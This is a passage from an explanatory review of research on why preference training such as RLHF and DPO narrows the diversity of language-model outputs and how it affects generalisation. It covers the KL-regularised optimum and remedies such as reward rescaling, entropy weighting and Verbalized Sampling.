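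How much the sameness matters depends on the use. A preference-tuned model may well produce a wider variety of working programs. But sampling many answers and taking a majority vote helps little, because the answers are nearly identical. On the school mathematics problems, voting over 16 answers improved the Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the base model. Even with voting, the base model remained well below the Think model's single-answer accuracy.

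Stories have no wrong answers, so removing errors can't explain a loss of diversity in them. Stories from the final Think and Instruct models beat the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons, but were about 63 per cent less diverse. Someone reading a single story would probably prefer the final models, though someone who wanted 16 different stories might not.

### Generalisation

Janiak and colleagues also tested how well RLHF generalises, using the same two sets of unfamiliar instructions as Kirk and colleagues. One of their measures was factuality, which here means how accurate and complete an answer is. They scored it by how often a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged an answer at least as good as a reference answer.

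Kirk and colleagues found a clearly smaller generalisation gap for RLHF only on Sequential Instructions. Janiak and colleagues did not find this for factuality. At temperature 1, the factuality gap on Sequential Instructions was 0.022 for RLHF and −0.018 for SFT (the negative number means the model did slightly better on the unfamiliar inputs). On AlpacaEval, the gap was 0.188 for RLHF and 0.135 for SFT. Janiak and colleagues write that SFT generalised worst on factuality, in line with the 2023 paper, but by these figures RLHF had a larger gap than SFT on both sets, and DPO had a smaller one.

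SFT did worse than preference training on most of the measures. As in 2023, the evidence that preference training improves performance on unfamiliar inputs is stronger than the evidence that it narrows the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The RLHF model was much safer than the SFT model. On one set of unfamiliar harmful requests, it complied 2 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the SFT model. But Janiak and colleagues had included safety examples in the preference training and none in the SFT data, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the data.

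Other work on SFT and generalisation, such as *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025), concerns RLVR. According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025), the SFT models in Chu's paper did well on familiar tasks but often failed when the instructions or images changed. Models trained with reinforcement learning after SFT handled the changes better. One task was a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but could have other values in the test.

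Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure in SFT and looked for its cause, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained models to give the moves as "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use numbers instead. A Qwen model's success rate fell from 98 per cent to zero. When the team changed the test so that the prompt still asked for numbers but the puzzle accepted only the old words, the same model solved 93 per cent. It could still play Sokoban, but it had learned to ignore instructions that had never varied in training.

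The team tried two changes to the SFT data. One replaced the move names with random words that each prompt explained. The other added worked reasoning to the answers. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates on three of the tests.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.19 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
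| SFT, worked reasoning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| SFT, both changes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

With both changes, SFT beat reinforcement learning on every Sokoban test and nearly every card test. The main exception was a Llama model on five-card games, where reinforcement learning solved 37 per cent and SFT solved 23 per cent.

This is good evidence that narrow data caused much of SFT's failure, but weaker evidence that SFT can replace reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct answers. SFT was therefore trained on solutions that reinforcement learning had helped to find. Varied prompts might also have improved reinforcement learning's results, but the main comparison doesn't include such a run.

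Both puzzles have answers that a computer can check, whereas Kirk and colleagues relied on imperfect scores from a reward model. Even so, the result raises a doubt about their comparison on news articles. They trained their SFT model to summarise only Reddit posts and did not test whether more varied examples would have helped it. A lack of variety is unlikely to fully explain RLHF's advantage, because AlpacaFarm's SFT model had learned from many kinds of instruction and RLHF still did better.

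## Is lower diversity an unavoidable price of alignment?

### The alignment tax

AI researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax, meaning that a model loses a capability or other useful property when developers train it to behave as people want. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic discussed the idea in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The mild methods they tried, such as a prompt that demonstrates good behaviour, did not make their large models worse at other tasks.

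OpenAI found a clearer drawback of RLHF in 2022, in the paper that introduced InstructGPT. RLHF made GPT-3 worse on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and translation from French to English. The researchers reversed most of these losses by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so that the model continued to train on ordinary text prediction. Raising the KL penalty worked less well. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Yong Lin and colleagues compared further remedies. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best balance between alignment and retained abilities.

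Lost diversity resembles this tax because it is also a side effect of training for something else. But lower benchmark scores mean that individual answers got worse, while lost diversity shows only when someone compares several answers, each of which may be better than before. Kirk and colleagues also found that RLHF models performed better than SFT models on unfamiliar inputs. That doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, which compared RLHF with the base model on skills the training had neglected.

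In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) uses the term for sameness in a model's answers. One way to check whether a model knows an answer is to ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. On 40 per cent of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster of similar wording. The check is useless on those questions because it can't distinguish a repeated wrong answer from a repeated right one.

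The loss of diversity varied widely between models. The share of questions whose answers all fell into a single cluster was 28.5 per cent for the tuned version of Qwen3-14B and 1 per cent for its base model, but only 0.5 per cent for a Tulu 3 model trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR. These models differ in more than their training recipes, and this measure would miss milder narrowing. Still, the figures suggest that alignment doesn't reduce diversity by a fixed amount. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports that the number of functionally different answers held steady or rose when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went through preference training, though that model had already been tuned once and may have lost diversity earlier.

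### Why the objective narrows outputs

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective asks for narrow outputs. They consider what a model would do if training solved the problem perfectly. The optimum, which earlier researchers had also derived, is:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

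As before, π₀ is the SFT model, r is the reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from rewriting the objective, which is the average of r − β log π + β log π₀ over the model's outputs. Substituting π* turns this into:

−β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x)

The second term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The first term is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible model under this objective.

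Z(x) cancels when we compare two outputs for the same input:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] · exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write either of two summaries, and one scores 0.5 higher than the other. The table shows how much more likely the optimal model is to write the higher-scoring one at each value of β that Kirk and colleagues tried.

| β | Odds in favour of the better summary | Its share of the two |
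|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | almost exactly 100% |
| 0.05 | about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |

Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into the chance that a person prefers one output to the other. On that scale, a difference of 0.5 means that people would pick the higher-scoring summary about 62 per cent of the time. With β at 0.05, the optimal model almost never writes the other summary, though people would choose it about 38 per cent of the time.

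When two outputs have the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the optimal model as in the SFT model. If the SFT model produces one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal model, whatever the value of β. This matters most in RLVR, where every correct answer typically gets the same reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for each. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the model had preferred from the start. This is a greater loss of diversity than the formula predicts, unless the model hardly ever wrote 2 before training. The formula describes where training should end up, but the training process can narrow the outputs further.

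*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how reinforcement learning can reduce diversity. A model learns only from the answers it samples. A correct answer that is already common is more likely to be sampled and rewarded, which makes it more common still, while a rare correct answer may never be sampled.

Some of this narrowing brings almost no gain in accuracy. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes through its training set. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Stopping at the fifth pass would have avoided that fall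 and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

### The conflict with the KL sweep

Kirk and colleagues found that outputs became less diverse when they raised β from 0.01 to 1, although according to the formula a larger β should make them more diverse.

A small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues matched the formula's prediction. A stronger penalty spread probability over more of the high-reward options, but it also left more on the poor ones. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) report the closest test with language models in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and varied the strength of the penalty in both RLHF and DPO. As the formula predicts, a weaker penalty made the favoured side more dominant.

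Dierking and colleagues used a different setup from the sweep. They trained on multiple-choice questions, and for RLHF they calculated the reward and the penalty exactly over the listed answers. Kirk and colleagues trained on whole summaries, where PPO has to estimate both from samples.

Stopping training too early can't explain the original result. At β = 1, the starting point and the optimum should both be diverse, so something in the training must have pushed the model away from both. Sampling noise might have done this. A large β makes the penalty a bigger part of the training signal, and if the penalty estimates are noisy, the model may drift towards whatever outputs it happened to sample. Running the same sweep with exact and with sampled calculations would test this.

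Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the KL penalty can even help diversity a little, because Olmo's Think models regained some content diversity during reinforcement learning without one. This fits the theory more easily, because a penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, and the Think models, unlike the SFT summarisers in the 2023 paper, were already narrow when reinforcement learning began.

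### Rescaling the rewards

If the objective asks for narrow outputs, one remedy is to change what it asks for. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the rewards in each batch of sampled outputs:

1. Choose a threshold for a good output, such as a high percentile of the batch's rewards.
2. Among the outputs above it, find the one that the starting model considers most likely. This is the anchor, z.
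3. Give every good output y a new reward, r(z) + β · (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)).
4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

The new reward is higher for good outputs that were less likely at the start. In the example where two equally correct answers start at odds of 15 to 1, the rarer one gets an extra β · log 15, or about 0.14 when β is 0.05. Putting the new rewards into the formula for the optimum cancels π₀(y), so every good output becomes equally likely.

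The drawback is that training no longer favors an excellent output over one that barely passes the threshold. This hardly matters for checkable tasks, where all correct answers are equally good. In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often and were as accurate as the ordinary runs.

To test open-ended requests, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot prompts with MARA and with RLOO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran MARA both with the usual KL penalty and with a version that reverses the order of the two models it compares.

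| | Training reward | Score from another reward model | N-gram diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, swapped KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

GX-Chen and colleagues say on their project page that MARA improves diversity "with no loss in quality". The quality scores roughly support this, since the training reward fell slightly and the other reward model's score rose. The diversity scores are less convincing. MARA increased variety of wording and the number of distinct answers, but embedding diversity, the measure closest to the Sentence-BERT scores in the 2023 paper, stayed as low as under RLOO.

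Gai and colleagues apply a similar idea to mathematics, with stronger results. Their method rewards unlikely answers only when they are correct. It improved both single-attempt accuracy and the chance of success over several attempts on every dataset and model they tried, so in this setting more diversity did not require less accuracy. Rewarding all unlikely answers, right or wrong, helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems with fewer solutions. Their method needs a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which isn't available for a summary or a story.

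### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, leave the rewards alone and change the penalty. The KL divergence combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's outputs, which is higher when they are more varied. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the model writes things that the SFT model finds unlikely. In ordinary RLHF, β sets the weight of both, so developers can't ask for more variety without also tying the model more closely to SFT. Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, α:

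r(x, y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

The optimum is then proportional to π₀^(β/α) · exp(r/α), so α now controls how sharply the model responds to differences in reward. When α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF.

Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer one answer to another, and the SFT model finds the two equally likely. With α and β both at 0.1, the optimal model gives the majority's answer 99.9999 per cent of the time. Doubling α to 0.2 lowers this only to 99.9 per cent. At α = 1, the model gives that answer 80 per cent of the time, which matches the population.

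Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity, which is slightly misleading. Korbak and his co-authors pointed out in 2022 that the optimum would be even narrower without the penalty. Diversity falls because the penalty's entropy term has so little weight at the usual settings.

Raising α is like raising the temperature, but it acts on whole texts and keeps the best ones the most likely. Raising the ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, so odd words accumulate over a long text. In one example, a model trained with DPO and sampled at temperature 1.4 began a story about a doctor and ended in fragments of computer code.

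The researchers tested a DPO version of the method on Mistral-7B, scoring 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. In all nine combinations, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature, and in six it also beat more careful sampling methods.

Quality still fell when they pushed α far enough, and the best results came well short of matching the population. They suggest noise in the data may be one reason. Raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in one dataset, and if much of that disagreement is carelessness, following the majority is sensible.

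The tradeoff was clearer in mathematics. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and the more varied models did worse with only one attempt. But on hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, the new method beat ordinary DPO by 10 per cent.

### Asking for several answers

Both of these methods require retraining. Verbalized Sampling requires only a different prompt, so people who can't change the model can also use it. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model for five responses and a probability for each, instead of a single response. They repeat the request until they have enough responses, and can ask for ones with probabilities below, say, 10 per cent to get more unusual results.

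The idea comes from their account of why models narrow. They argue that people prefer familiar text, so a reward model learns to add a bonus for typical outputs:

r(x, y) = true quality + b · log π₀(y|x)

With this reward, the optimal policy raises π₀ to the power 1 + b/β, up to normalization. If b equals β, the odds between two equally good jokes go from 15 to 1 to 225 to 1. Zhang and colleagues looked for the bonus in 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, and found that raters thought the more typical answer more helpful. This supports the theory, though equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical.

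On this account, a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but a model asked for five jokes with probabilities gives a typical list, which contains different jokes.

In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
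|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. An outside test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also casts doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the answers when asked for a plain list of up to 100, and 87 per cent when also asked for probabilities. A Llama model did about equally well with both prompts.

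The basic version lowered quality somewhat, but larger models lost less quality and gained more diversity. In larger models, asking the model to think step by step first avoided the drop in quality.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the diversity of poems through the training of a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. After DPO, the model retained 24 per cent of the base model's diversity when asked directly for a poem, and 67 per cent with Verbalized Sampling.

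This seems to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without further training. But the only inference-time change they tested was to stop the Think models from reasoning before they answered. They did not ask the models for lists or probabilities, so their conclusion is too broad.

Other changes to the input can also affect diversity. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that chat templates, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, make outputs more alike, even at high temperatures.

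Karouzos and colleagues are right in a narrower sense. A new prompt doesn't change how the model responds to the old one, and in the Tulu test the outputs were still a third less diverse than the base model's. Their Olmo models were also much smaller, and smaller models gained less from Verbalized Sampling.

Prompting also depends on the model still being able to produce the alternatives. Dierking and colleagues tested this by telling their models to answer from the side that training had opposed. The models could do this at first but got worse at it as training went on. On most of the questions where they failed, they could no longer identify which answer belonged to that side. They kept the ability longer when writing freely than when choosing between set answers, but eventually lost much of it in free writing too.

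The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided. Companies train their models on many aims at once, so the decline may be much milder in practice. The decline was also reversible with a little extra training on matching answers to viewpoints, which raised a Llama model's ability to follow either side from near zero to over 90 per cent on new questions. The model mostly kept its trained preference when nobody asked for a particular view.
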